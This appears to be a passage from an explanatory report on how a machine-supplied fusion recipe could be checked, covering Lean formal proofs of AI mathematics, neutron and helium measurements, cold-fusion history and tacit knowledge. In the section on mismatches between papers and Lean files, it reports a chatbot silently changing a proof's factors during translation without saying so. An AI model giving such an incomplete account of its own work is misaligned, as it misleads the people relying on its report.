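Gómez-Serrano and colleagues set up the problem and wrote a detailed plan of the proof in July 2026. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, all language models, to fill in technical details and help with calculations. They checked all the statements and proofs themselves and take responsibility for them. They also supply a *formal proof*, written so that a small computer program can check every step. Language models wrote the formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, under the researchers' guidance.

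Lean checks whether each step follows from earlier steps, definitions and a few basic assumptions, called axioms. The check does not depend on who wrote the steps or whether anyone finds them illuminating. People can ignore most of the code, but they still have to read three things.

Readers need to check the theorem's statement first, since Lean can confirm only the statement that somebody typed in. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues put their statement in a separate file and explain it line by line in about twelve pages, for mathematicians who don't know Lean.

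The definitions matter just as much, because a familiar word can have the wrong meaning in the code. A magnetic field that is zero everywhere, with constant pressure, satisfies both equations. If the definition of "equilibrium" had left out the nested pressure surfaces, this case might have counted, and Lean would have accepted a worthless theorem. The actual definition excludes it by requiring the pressure to have a nonzero slope everywhere except on the central circle. It also requires the field in the equations to be the same one the theorem uses to compare different solutions. Without that requirement, a proof could have used one field in the equations and another in the comparison.

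Finally, a reader should check the axioms, because anyone can "prove" a claim by assuming it. The proof of the counterexample relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The file that displays the theorem contains two uses of *sorry*, Lean's marker for a missing proof, but a companion file supplies both proofs.

A formal proof thus serves as a certificate, but a person still has to do some reading. Reading twelve pages is much easier than following 130, but it still takes a mathematician who knows what the conjecture means.

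### When the explanation and the certificate differ

Many AI-generated results now come as two documents, a paper for people and a Lean file for the computer. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a successful check of the Lean file may not confirm the paper.

In one test, a chatbot was given a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals +1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was sound, but the written proof was still wrong.

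Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result has. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it proves something weaker, and it reaches its result by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code cannot verify the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer program can be guaranteed to solve, because prose is ambiguous.

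The mismatch matters a great deal to someone who plans to use the explanation, though hardly at all to someone who wants only the theorem. If a machine supplied the fusion recipe with a formal proof of some prediction and a readable account of why the foil heats up, checking the proof would not show that the account was right. A technician who relied on the account to adjust step 317 could make a mistake even though the proof was valid.

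### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Philosophers debated proofs that nobody can read long before language models could write them. In 1979, Tymoczko objected to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. He held that a proof should be convincing, possible to formalize and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Mathematicians believed the computer's part because a program had run successfully, which to Tymoczko looked like experimental evidence. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had to change the concept of proof and let empirical evidence into mathematics.

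To illustrate the worry, Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars with a brilliant mathematician named Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then begins to announce results without proofs. The Martians trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko asked how an appeal to a computer differs in form from an appeal to Simon. He thought any difference had to come from the evidence that computers are reliable.

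Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that ordinary proofs already contain calculations, and that people trust these because they believe the person or machine that did them is reliable. The computer proof therefore only used more of a kind of evidence that mathematicians already relied on.

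The history of the theorem supports the replies on one point, that a proof can be surveyable and still be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof short enough for anyone to survey, and mathematicians missed its flaw for eleven years until Percy Heawood found it. In 1997 four mathematicians published a simpler computer proof with 633 configurations to check, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem, including the computer's part. A small checking program confirmed every step of the formal proof, which left little doubt about the result.

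Tymoczko was right, however, that something is missing, because going through 633 cases doesn't help anyone understand why the theorem is true. This lack of understanding doesn't make the theorem less certain. He was also right that belief in the result depends partly on physical facts, such as whether a processor works properly. The risk of error is small, since people can rerun the check on different machines or write another checker.

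Formal proofs also reduce the resemblance to Simon. If a machine provides a formal proof of its theory of fusion, people can check the proof with a program that the machine didn't write, instead of relying on the machine's report that it has verified the theory.

### OpenAI's proofs

The largest test of this way of working began on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had solved a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid, as the Navier–Stokes equations describe it, always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof constructs a flow whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that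 another model took 17 more for the Lean version.

Mathematicians mostly believed the result but disliked the paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the Lean code compiled as expected. Javier Gómez-Serrano saw a consensus that the proof was correct, but he called the 166-page paper "not written for humans". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the paper.

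The fact that the Lean code compiles doesn't show that its theorem matches Clay's problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that, as of 20 September, its author had found no announcement of an audit of this by anyone outside OpenAI. Anders Hansen, one of the three people who found the mismatch between the paper and the code, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

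By late November, Clay had not formally accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes Clay as saying that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be deliberately unhurried. Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to have won general acceptance, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. OpenAI's solution relies on an outside force that stirs the fluid, which Clay's wording allows. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed a solution without any such force. One key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released, so nobody outside their team could fully check the solution.

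In October OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. The manuscripts with formal proofs deserve much more trust, and an expert checking one can start with the statement and definitions. Somebody has to read the full argument in each of the others, and several hundred long manuscripts would keep the few qualified readers busy for years. At a meeting in London late that month, mathematicians complained that AI companies were flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers.

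OpenAI handled a later result more carefully. It claimed to have shown that *Yang–Mills theory*, a framework that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. They then declared themselves satisfied, though they did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI had not made public.

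In the most extreme case, on 20 November, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code, produced with Anthropic's model Claude, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A four-page note accompanied the code in place of a paper. According to the same Hindustan Times explainer, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, which covers events up to 24 November, reports that no outsider had yet confirmed the statement. The explainer is probably more reliable, because it quotes the signed certification directly. Alpöge admitted that he did not yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out.

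### Why the fusion recipe has no complete certificate

A theorem about equations can be certified correct and still describe something that never happens. The flow in OpenAI's proof becomes infinitely fast, which real water cannot do, so the Navier–Stokes equations have stopped describing water by that point. Landreman's solution assumes a plasma that conducts electricity perfectly, which no real plasma does. It also does not show whether a small disturbance would destroy the plasma or which coils could produce the magnetic field. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory long before OpenAI's proof because the theory's predictions agree with measurements.

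Suppose the machine supplied a set of equations for the deuterium and the metal, along with a formal proof that they predict 100 watts. The theorem would have the form "if these equations and starting values describe the device, then it produces 100 watts". A computer can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but only physical tests can settle whether real palladium obeys the equations, whether the foil contains an impurity they ignore, or whether a technician carried out step 212 as written.

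Checks on paper are still worth doing because they can expose a bad recipe before anyone builds the device. For example, the machine's own equations might give three watts or violate conservation of energy. A proof could also establish facts within the theory, such as a limit on how much heat the device could produce, but engineers would have to confirm that limit by other means before relying on it for safety.

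Other physicists could also run an independent simulation. They would write their own program to solve the machine's equations and compare the result with the predicted 100 watts. This would catch mistakes in the machine's program, such as a wrong sign or a step size too coarse to follow rapid changes. It would not catch a mistake in the equations, because both programs would use the same ones.

Programs can also share hidden assumptions. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues point out that VMEC and DESC, two programs for computing plasma equilibria, both assume nested pressure surfaces. Agreement between the programs is therefore no evidence that such surfaces exist, and it took exact mathematics to find out whether they do.

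Exact solutions are also a good way to test the programs themselves. Someone can run a program on a case with a known answer and measure its error, and Landreman supplies scripts that make this comparison. His solutions have a symmetry that many programs can use to save work, so they do not test the parts of a program that run without it. The solutions that Issan and colleagues found do test those parts.

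Once physicists had a simulation they trusted to solve the machine's equations, they could use it to test changes that the 400 steps don't cover. They could make the foil a tenth thicker, change a temperature or add an impurity, and see whether the predicted heat vanished or rose to a dangerous level. They could also apply the equations to other people's past experiments. Equations that predict 100 watts from a new device should also predict the modest gain that the Thunderbird Reactor got from loading extra deuterium into its palladium. If they didn't, physicists would have good reason to doubt the recipe before buying any materials.

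## What measurements would show that the recipe produces fusion?

If the recipe passed the checks on paper, physicists could build the device and measure its heat and the particles that fusion produces. Many processes produce heat, but the particles are much harder to mistake for anything else. Physicists can also calculate how many particles 100 watts of ordinary fusion must produce.

### The products of deuterium fusion

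Two deuterium nuclei almost always fuse in one of two ways, each about half the time:

- deuterium + deuterium → helium-3 + neutron, which releases 3.27 MeV
- deuterium + deuterium → tritium + proton, which releases 4.03 MeV

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is 1.602 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The neutron carries 2.45 MeV of the energy in the first reaction, and the proton carries 3.02 MeV in the second. About one time in ten million, the nuclei instead form ordinary helium, helium-4, and emit a gamma ray.

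The number of neutrons follows from the promised heat:

1. The two reactions release 3.65 MeV on average, or 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules.
2. A power of 100 watts is 100 joules a second, so the device needs 100 ÷ (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) = 1.71 × 10¹⁴ reactions a second.
3. Half of these release a neutron, which makes about 8.6 × 10¹³ neutrons a second.

This is a minimum because neutrons carry about a third of the energy. If they escaped without warming the device, it would need more reactions to give 100 watts of measurable heat.

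Fusing deuterium with tritium releases much more energy than fusing deuterium alone: 17.6 MeV, of which the neutron carries 14.1 MeV and a helium-4 nucleus 3.5 MeV. At 100 watts, this reaction would produce about 3.5 × 10¹³ neutrons a second, fewer than deuterium alone would, but each neutron would have almost six times the energy. *Effects of 3D printed capsule material on activation thin foil irradiation* (2026) gives a rate of up to 5 × 10¹⁹ neutrons a second at 140 megawatts for SPARC, a tokamak under construction in the United States. That rate scales down to about the same number at 100 watts. The recipe uses only deuterium, although some of the tritium it made might also fuse.

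A source emitting 8.6 × 10¹³ neutrons a second has a high rate by the standards of fusion research. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports a company's claim to have produced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in a single shot. The benchtop device would emit that many every 15 milliseconds.

### Shielding before the first run

At one metre, the neutrons would be spread over a sphere of about 126,000 square centimetres, and each square centimetre would receive 6.8 × 10⁸ of them every second. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, 29 million neutrons of 2.5 MeV per square centimetre is a dose of one *rem*. An unshielded technician at that distance would therefore receive about 23 rem a second and would pass the annual limit for American radiation workers, 5 rem, in a fifth of a second.

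The rem is a poor measure of immediate injury because it includes a factor of nine for the long-term harm that neutrons of this energy do. Without that factor, the dose is about 0.026 *grays* a second, where a gray is one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of body. Radiation sickness begins at around one gray, which the technician would receive in about 40 seconds. Four grays of gamma rays kill roughly half of untreated people, and the technician would reach that dose in two and a half minutes, without feeling anything during the exposure. Neutrons do at least as much damage per gray as gamma rays, so the real times could be shorter.

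A device that mostly failed could still be dangerous. At a thousandth of the promised power, it would give off a tenth of a watt, which someone checking by hand could easily miss, but a person one metre away would reach the annual radiation dose limit in under four minutes. Technicians therefore need to build a shield before they start the device, rather than waiting to see whether it warms up.

They would need the shield, the radiation alarms and a remote switch in place before the first run, however unlikely they thought success was. For someone to work full-time one metre from the device, the shield would have to reduce the dose by a factor of more than 30 million. That would probably take well over a metre of water or concrete.

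### Counting the neutrons

Neutrons have no electric charge, so instruments detect them indirectly, through what they do to other nuclei. Physicists like to use several kinds of instrument because each has its own weaknesses. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California used several when it first got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had put in.

On 5 December 2022, NIF's 192 laser beams delivered 2.05 megajoules to a small metal can holding a capsule of deuterium and tritium. The capsule collapsed and released 3.1 megajoules. Abu-Shawareb (2024), in *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*, describes how the researchers established this:

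- In one spectrometer, neutrons knocked charged particles out of a foil, and a magnet sorted the particles by energy.
- Three zirconium foils became radioactive when fast neutrons hit them, and the researchers counted the radioactive atoms afterwards.
- Four or five other detectors measured how long neutrons took to arrive, which gives their speed.
- The fusion reheated the metal can, and the extra X-rays from it gave another estimate of the energy.

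The spectrometer and the foils gave a total of 1.12 × 10¹⁸ neutrons. Multiplying this by 17.6 MeV gives 3.16 megajoules, in line with the published figure. The X-ray estimate agreed, but the researchers had calibrated it against the neutron yields of earlier shots, so it could not have exposed an error shared by all the neutron measurements. Bachmann, Baker and colleagues (2023) report in *Observations and properties of the first laboratory fusion experiment* that foils at up to 48 places around the chamber showed how evenly the neutrons came out.

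Bachmann and colleagues also report that results can vary even when experts repeat a known procedure. A shot in August 2021 yielded 1.33 megajoules, but an attempt to repeat it that October yielded 0.43 megajoules, mainly because the capsule collapsed less evenly.

NIF's record fusion yield is now 8.6 megajoules, produced with 2.08 megajoules of laser light on 7 April 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. The record still stood on 25 November 2026, when a Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), described the capsule used to set it. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that damage to the optics forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy between those dates.

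NIF's record shot released more than four times the energy of the laser light, but that comparison leaves out the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity the lasers use per shot. A test of the fusion recipe should count all the electricity that goes in, including what the pumps and heaters use. If the recipe worked, the device would release as much energy in a day as NIF's record shot did.

Physicists could adapt most of NIF's methods to a benchtop experiment. Zirconium foils respond only to neutrons above about 12 MeV, so they would miss neutrons from the fusion of deuterium alone. Indium foils would work instead, because neutrons of much lower energy can make them radioactive. Physicists could place foils at several distances to check that the neutrons came from the device, since the count should fall to about a quarter when the distance doubles. They could also use spectrometers to check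 that the neutrons had the expected energy of 2.45 MeV.

If the device gave off 100 watts and the detectors found no neutrons beyond the natural background, that would be strong evidence against ordinary fusion, because the expected signal at one metre is billions of times stronger than the background. One detector could be faulty, but several different ones would be very unlikely to all miss a signal that large. The device is also far too small to absorb the neutrons itself.

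The metal might conceivably suppress the first reaction and leave only the second, which emits no neutrons but makes radioactive tritium. Even if the second reaction accounted for only its normal half of the fusions, a day's run would produce enough tritium for 13 billion decays a second, and ordinary laboratory counters can detect a few decays a second. If the physicists found neither neutrons nor tritium, they could rule out both ordinary reactions as the source of the heat.

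### Testing a route without neutrons

The machine's output might describe a reaction unknown to physics, in which deuterium nuclei merge into helium-4 and pass all the energy released to the metal without emitting neutrons. This would be a much bolder claim than 100 watts from ordinary fusion. In the rare known reaction that makes helium-4 from two deuterium nuclei, a gamma ray carries away nearly all of the 23.8 MeV. At 100 watts, that reaction would emit 2.6 × 10¹³ gamma rays a second, which would also be dangerous, so the unknown reaction would have to occur without emitting them too. Physicists could test the claim by measuring the total heat and looking for helium, without knowing how the reaction was supposed to work.

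They would measure the heat with a *calorimeter*. In one common type, water flows around the device and carries off the heat. The power equals the mass of water passing each second, multiplied by its rise in temperature and by the 4.18 joules needed to warm a gram of water by one degree. At ten grams per second, 100 watts warms the water by 2.4 degrees.

The physicists would calibrate the calorimeter by replacing the device with an electric heater of known power and checking that they measured that power correctly. They should repeat this at several powers and with the heater in different positions, in case some heat escapes without warming the water.

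A device that produces 100 watts for 30 days releases 259 megajoules. A sealed device can't draw oxygen from the air, so any chemical fuel would have to include its own. A kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen releases about 16 megajoules when it forms water. Beryllium and oxygen, one of the most energetic combinations known, release about 24. A one-kilogram device running on chemical fuel therefore couldn't produce 100 watts for even three days, so a month-long test could rule out chemical fuel even if the measurement had a large error.

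The heat test doesn't rule out energy from outside the device, so independent engineers would have to measure the power in every wire, with meters that can follow rapid pulses. It also doesn't rule out other nuclear sources. About 180 grams of plutonium-238, which powers space probes, gives off 100 watts for years. A fraudster could hide that much inside a one-kilogram device, so the physicists would also have to scan it for radioactive material.

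If the device splits heavy water, some of the input energy leaves with the deuterium and oxygen gas. Researchers often subtract this energy, about 1.54 watts per ampere of current, when they calculate how much heat to expect. But if some of the gas recombines inside the device, that energy returns as heat and looks like an excess. This error would need a current of at least 65 amperes to produce 100 watts of false excess heat, so measuring the current shows whether it could explain the result.

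The amount of helium also follows from the heat. At 23.8 MeV per atom, 100 watts corresponds to 2.6 × 10¹³ atoms a second, or about 0.08 cubic centimetres of gas a day at ordinary pressure. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms and molecules by mass, can easily measure that much. But air contains about five parts per million of helium, so 16 litres of air hold as much as the device would make in a day.

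A leak would bring in other gases along with the helium. Air is nearly one per cent argon, so 16 litres of air would contain about 150 cubic centimetres of it. If the helium appeared without the argon, air could not have leaked in through a crack.

Helium passes through glass and rubber more easily than argon, so the physicists should use a metal vessel. In a one-litre vessel, helium seeping in from ordinary air would level off at about 0.005 cubic centimetres, a sixteenth of a day's production. But many laboratories have helium cylinders, and the air around them can contain far more helium. The physicists would have to keep the cylinders out of the room and measure the helium already in the palladium and the deuterium.

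Finding the right amount of helium would be stronger evidence than finding some. If the machine's account is correct, the device produces about 2.6 × 10¹¹ helium atoms per joule of heat, however long it runs. Helium from a leak would instead build up over time, even when the device was off. Some of the helium produced may stay trapped in the metal, so the physicists would need to melt the foil afterwards to release it.

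A heat source that passed the month-long test but made no helium would still be a remarkable discovery, though the machine's explanation would be wrong.

### Controls

The most useful control is a second device built exactly the same way but with ordinary hydrogen in place of deuterium. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a badly placed thermometer, a chemical reaction in the foil or a faulty power meter should affect both devices about equally, while deuterium fusion can occur only in the device that contains deuterium.

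The match isn't perfect, because palladium absorbs the two gases somewhat differently. This would be a serious problem for an excess of half a watt, but would hardly matter for an excess of 100 watts. If the hydrogen device became just as hot, something other than deuterium fusion would have to explain the heat.

The people who run the devices and read the instruments shouldn't know which is which. Someone else could fill identical bottles, label them with a code and keep the code sealed until the analysts report their results. The helium laboratory should receive coded samples too, including ordinary air and some with a known amount of added helium. Otherwise an analyst who expects helium from one flask may repeat a disappointing measurement and accept a pleasing one.

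The order of the runs can also mislead people, because equipment changes as it warms up and ages. *Enhanced D-D Fusion Rates when the Coulomb Barrier Is Lowered by Electrons* (2021) reports that neutron counts rose as a target bombarded with deuterium was given a more negative voltage. Heating by the beam might have caused the increase by changing the amount of deuterium in the target. The experimenters therefore ran six voltages in random order, then reshuffled them and repeated the runs. The increase still followed the voltage, so gradual heating was an unlikely cause.

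Finally, outsiders should bring their own calorimeter, power meters and neutron detectors, and choose when to use them. They don't need to know the machine's theory. If the effect appeared only on the builders' instruments, the instruments would be the likely cause.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion in a jar. They used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. The palladium absorbed deuterium, and the cell gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Their evidence failed several of the tests above.

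Fleischmann and Pons reported some neutrons, but about a billion times fewer than ordinary fusion would have emitted in producing the heat. They concluded that most of the energy came from an unknown nuclear process. Even the few neutrons they reported were doubtful. Water emits 2.22 MeV gamma rays when it captures neutrons, and they published a peak in their gamma-ray measurements as evidence of this. Richard Petrasso and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed that the peak was narrower than the detector could have recorded and lacked another feature that such gamma rays always produce. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, which is sympathetic to the field, also lists the gamma-ray spectrum among the problems with the claim.

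The heat measurements had weaknesses as well. The first paper gave no results from a control cell with ordinary water. Nathan Lewis and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology built similar cells and found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or helium. They noticed that the temperature varied within a poorly stirred cell, so the apparent heat depended on where the thermometer was.

Other laboratories made the opposite mistake. Researchers at Georgia Tech announced that they had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because their detector reacted to heat. Such a detector would be especially misleading in a test of the fusion recipe, because a device that became hot for any reason would seem to be emitting neutrons.

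Within months, a US Department of Energy panel recommended against further funding, as Berlinguette recounts. In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation, which eventually involved about 30 researchers at MIT, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere. According to the University of British Columbia's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), the equipment included a purpose-built calorimeter that could detect unexplained heat at high temperatures and pressures. The group's report in *Nature*, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), states that the work had produced no evidence of the effect.

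The group did not consider the question completely closed, arguing that nobody had yet properly tested cold fusion under the conditions in which it is supposed to occur. In the 1990s, researchers at SRI International in California had reported excess heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. Berlinguette told Discover Magazine, in *What Is Cold Fusion?*, that this state is too unstable to hold long enough for reliable measurements.

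This is a fair point, but it also gives believers a way to explain away every failure. Testers could avoid this by having the machine specify in advance how much deuterium the foil must contain. Technicians can estimate that amount during loading from the metal's electrical resistance. If the foil reached the specified value and produced no excess heat, nobody could later claim that it had contained too little deuterium.

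### Fusion in metal foils

Some of the same researchers later built the Thunderbird Reactor, whose ion beam produces fusion in palladium, though far too little to heat anything. In 2025, they let the neutron count level off before switching on the cell, then measured a 15% gain from electrochemical loading. One volt had the effect of about 800 atmospheres of pressure, according to the University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025).

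Nature Asia's *電気化学を用いた核融合反応速度の促進* reports that the experiment produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input. It would need 15 billion times that output to match its input, and 100 billion times to reach the recipe's 100 watts. No calorimeter could detect a billionth of a watt next to 15 watts of electrical power. But deuterium fusion at that power still emits about 860 neutrons a second, and the team measured neutrons rather than heat.

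The result doesn't support the 1989 claims, because the fast ions cause the fusion. Two Stanford researchers who were not involved wrote in a commentary, quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Solve 35-Year-Old Fusion Mystery With Bench-Top Reactor*, that electrochemistry prepared the target but "does not, in itself, produce fusion".

A later experiment comes closer to the kind of unexpected result the fusion recipe would have to produce. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, used much slower ions and foils of palladium and titanium. Deuterium nuclei repel each other, so the fusion rate should drop steeply as the ions slow down. Electrons in the metal partly shield the nuclei from each other, which makes the drop less steep. This effect is called *screening*. The review *Nuclear fusion in muonic molecules and in deuterated metals*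 (2008) concluded that the screening measured in palladium was too weak to account for cold fusion.

Karahadian and colleagues found that the fusion rate stopped falling below 2,500 electronvolts. At the lowest energy, it was more than 10¹⁸ times the rate expected for bare nuclei, and nearly a billion times the rate expected even with screening. These factors are so large partly because the expected rates are almost zero. The measured rate was still far too low for the reaction to be a source of energy.

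The team used several of the checks that the fusion recipe would need. They detected both the 2.45 MeV neutrons and the 3.02 MeV protons from the two ordinary reactions, and loading the foil with extra deuterium raised both counts similarly. When they turned off the beam and left the electrochemical cell running, the proton count fell to the background level, so they saw no sign of fusion from electrochemistry alone.

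Their result is reported in a preprint, and a few faster ions in the beam could also make the rate level off, so other groups should repeat the measurement with different equipment. Karahadian and colleagues suggest further tests with ions other than deuterium, and ordinary hydrogen would be an obvious choice. If a hydrogen beam on a deuterium-free foil still produced the signal near 3 MeV, that signal could not come from deuterium fusion.

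## What does a successful or failed attempt show?

Technicians have to build the fusion device from the 400 steps before anyone can measure its heat or neutrons. Written instructions often leave out something a builder needs, so if the device stays cold, the fault might lie with how the technicians built it and not with the recipe. A hot device would be better evidence, but apparent successes have misled people too.

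### Skills that nobody wrote down

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of laser that uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. An electric discharge has to pass evenly through the gas, but at that pressure it tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 and kept the solution secret until announcing it in 1970.

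By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser.

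Some of the gaps in the published articles were deliberate. One of the Canadian scientists told Collins that an article always contained enough to show that its authors had built the laser, but never enough for anyone else to build it. In other cases the builders didn't know what mattered. One laboratory's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A Canadian scientist noticed this only because of previous experience.

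Builders also worried about things that didn't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group tried this and found it impossibly difficult. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

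The missing skill is *tacit knowledge*. Collins (2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions. A baker who can feel when dough is ready has this kind of knowledge.

Technicians following the fusion recipe can't visit a laboratory with a working device, because there isn't one. The machine may not be able to help them either, because it has never heated a foil. Two people told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who, similarly, had all the details of the laser but had never built one.

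However, the 400 steps might be far more complete than the early laser articles, many of which only claimed to be first. Collins also grants that his example probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that a physicist's training covered few of its skills. A later article did give scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

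*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for missing skills. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks without human help. One randomly chosen group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

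Chance could easily explain that difference. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The group with language models did get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some skills are easier to show than to describe.

The trial is only a rough guide to the fusion recipe. The participants were novices who received goals instead of detailed steps, and newer models may help more than those of mid-2025. But trained biologists do this kind of work routinely, and 94% of the participants failed to complete the core sequence, so someone who knew only about these attempts might have concluded that the tasks were impossible.

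### Can robots carry out the steps?

A robot can't use a skill that nobody has programmed into it, so if a robot can complete a procedure, every action in it exists as an explicit command. Laboratories have begun to combine such robots with machines that choose the experiments. Malone describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois in which an AI proposes electronic materials, robots make and test them, and the results guide the next proposals.

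The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, has published more detail about failed attempts. Its robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace and examine the product with X-rays. Programs trained on published chemistry propose the first recipes, and another program suggests changes if those fail. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab tried 353 recipes for 57 materials in 17 days. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target, although calculations had predicted that 50 of the materials would be stable and the rest nearly so. Good evidence that a material can exist therefore doesn't show which recipe will make it.

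The A-Lab's robots also could not regrind and reheat a product by themselves, as chemists often do when powders have reacted incompletely. When the researchers did this by hand and raised the temperature, two more of the target materials formed.

Robots would therefore solve part of the problem for the fusion recipe. People would still have to work out how a robot should handle a thin foil, and without a camera it might carry on with a cracked one. The greatest benefit would be the record, because if the device stayed cold, engineers could look up the temperature the foil had reached in step 317. They would still need to check the thermometer, since a robot with a faulty one would make the same mistake every time.

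### Why failure is ambiguous

If the device stays cold, the recipe may be wrong, the technicians or robots may have carried it out badly, or the instruments may have missed the heat. Collins became interested in this kind of ambiguity through a dispute about gravitational waves.

Around 1970, Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. This could have meant that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were worse than his. A good detector would register gravitational waves if any were strong enough to detect, but the physicists disagreed about whether any were.

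Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) recalls arguing in 1975 that repeating an experiment could not by itself show whether a claimed phenomenon was real, because nobody could tell whether the repeat had been done properly. Perovic (2017) explains in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that, for Collins, an agreement that comes essentially from outside the experiment ends the circle.

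Allan Franklin, a physicist who also writes about the history and philosophy of experiments, replied that physicists can break the circle by calibration. They give an instrument a signal they already understand and see whether it responds. Weber's critics sent electrical pulses of known energy into the bars, and their method of analysis detected these pulses much better than Weber's did.

Weber had also found matching signals in two sets of data that he thought were simultaneous. Critics objected that the sets had been recorded four hours apart, according to Nautilus. By 1975 most physicists had concluded that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated.

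Calibration assumes that the test signal resembles the real one closely enough. Collins points out in notes published by Cardiff University that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the electrical pulses as a test. That is true, but he would then have needed to explain why a bar should respond to gravitational waves and not to a pulse of the same energy. Franklin's reply seems convincing when physicists have a well-understood substitute for the real signal.

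Experimenters can test the fusion device's instruments with known signals, using an electric heater for the calorimeter and a known neutron source for the neutron detector. The regress is a greater problem for building the device. If a working device is the only proof that technicians carried out all 400 steps correctly, someone who believes the instructions can blame the technicians whenever a device produces no heat.

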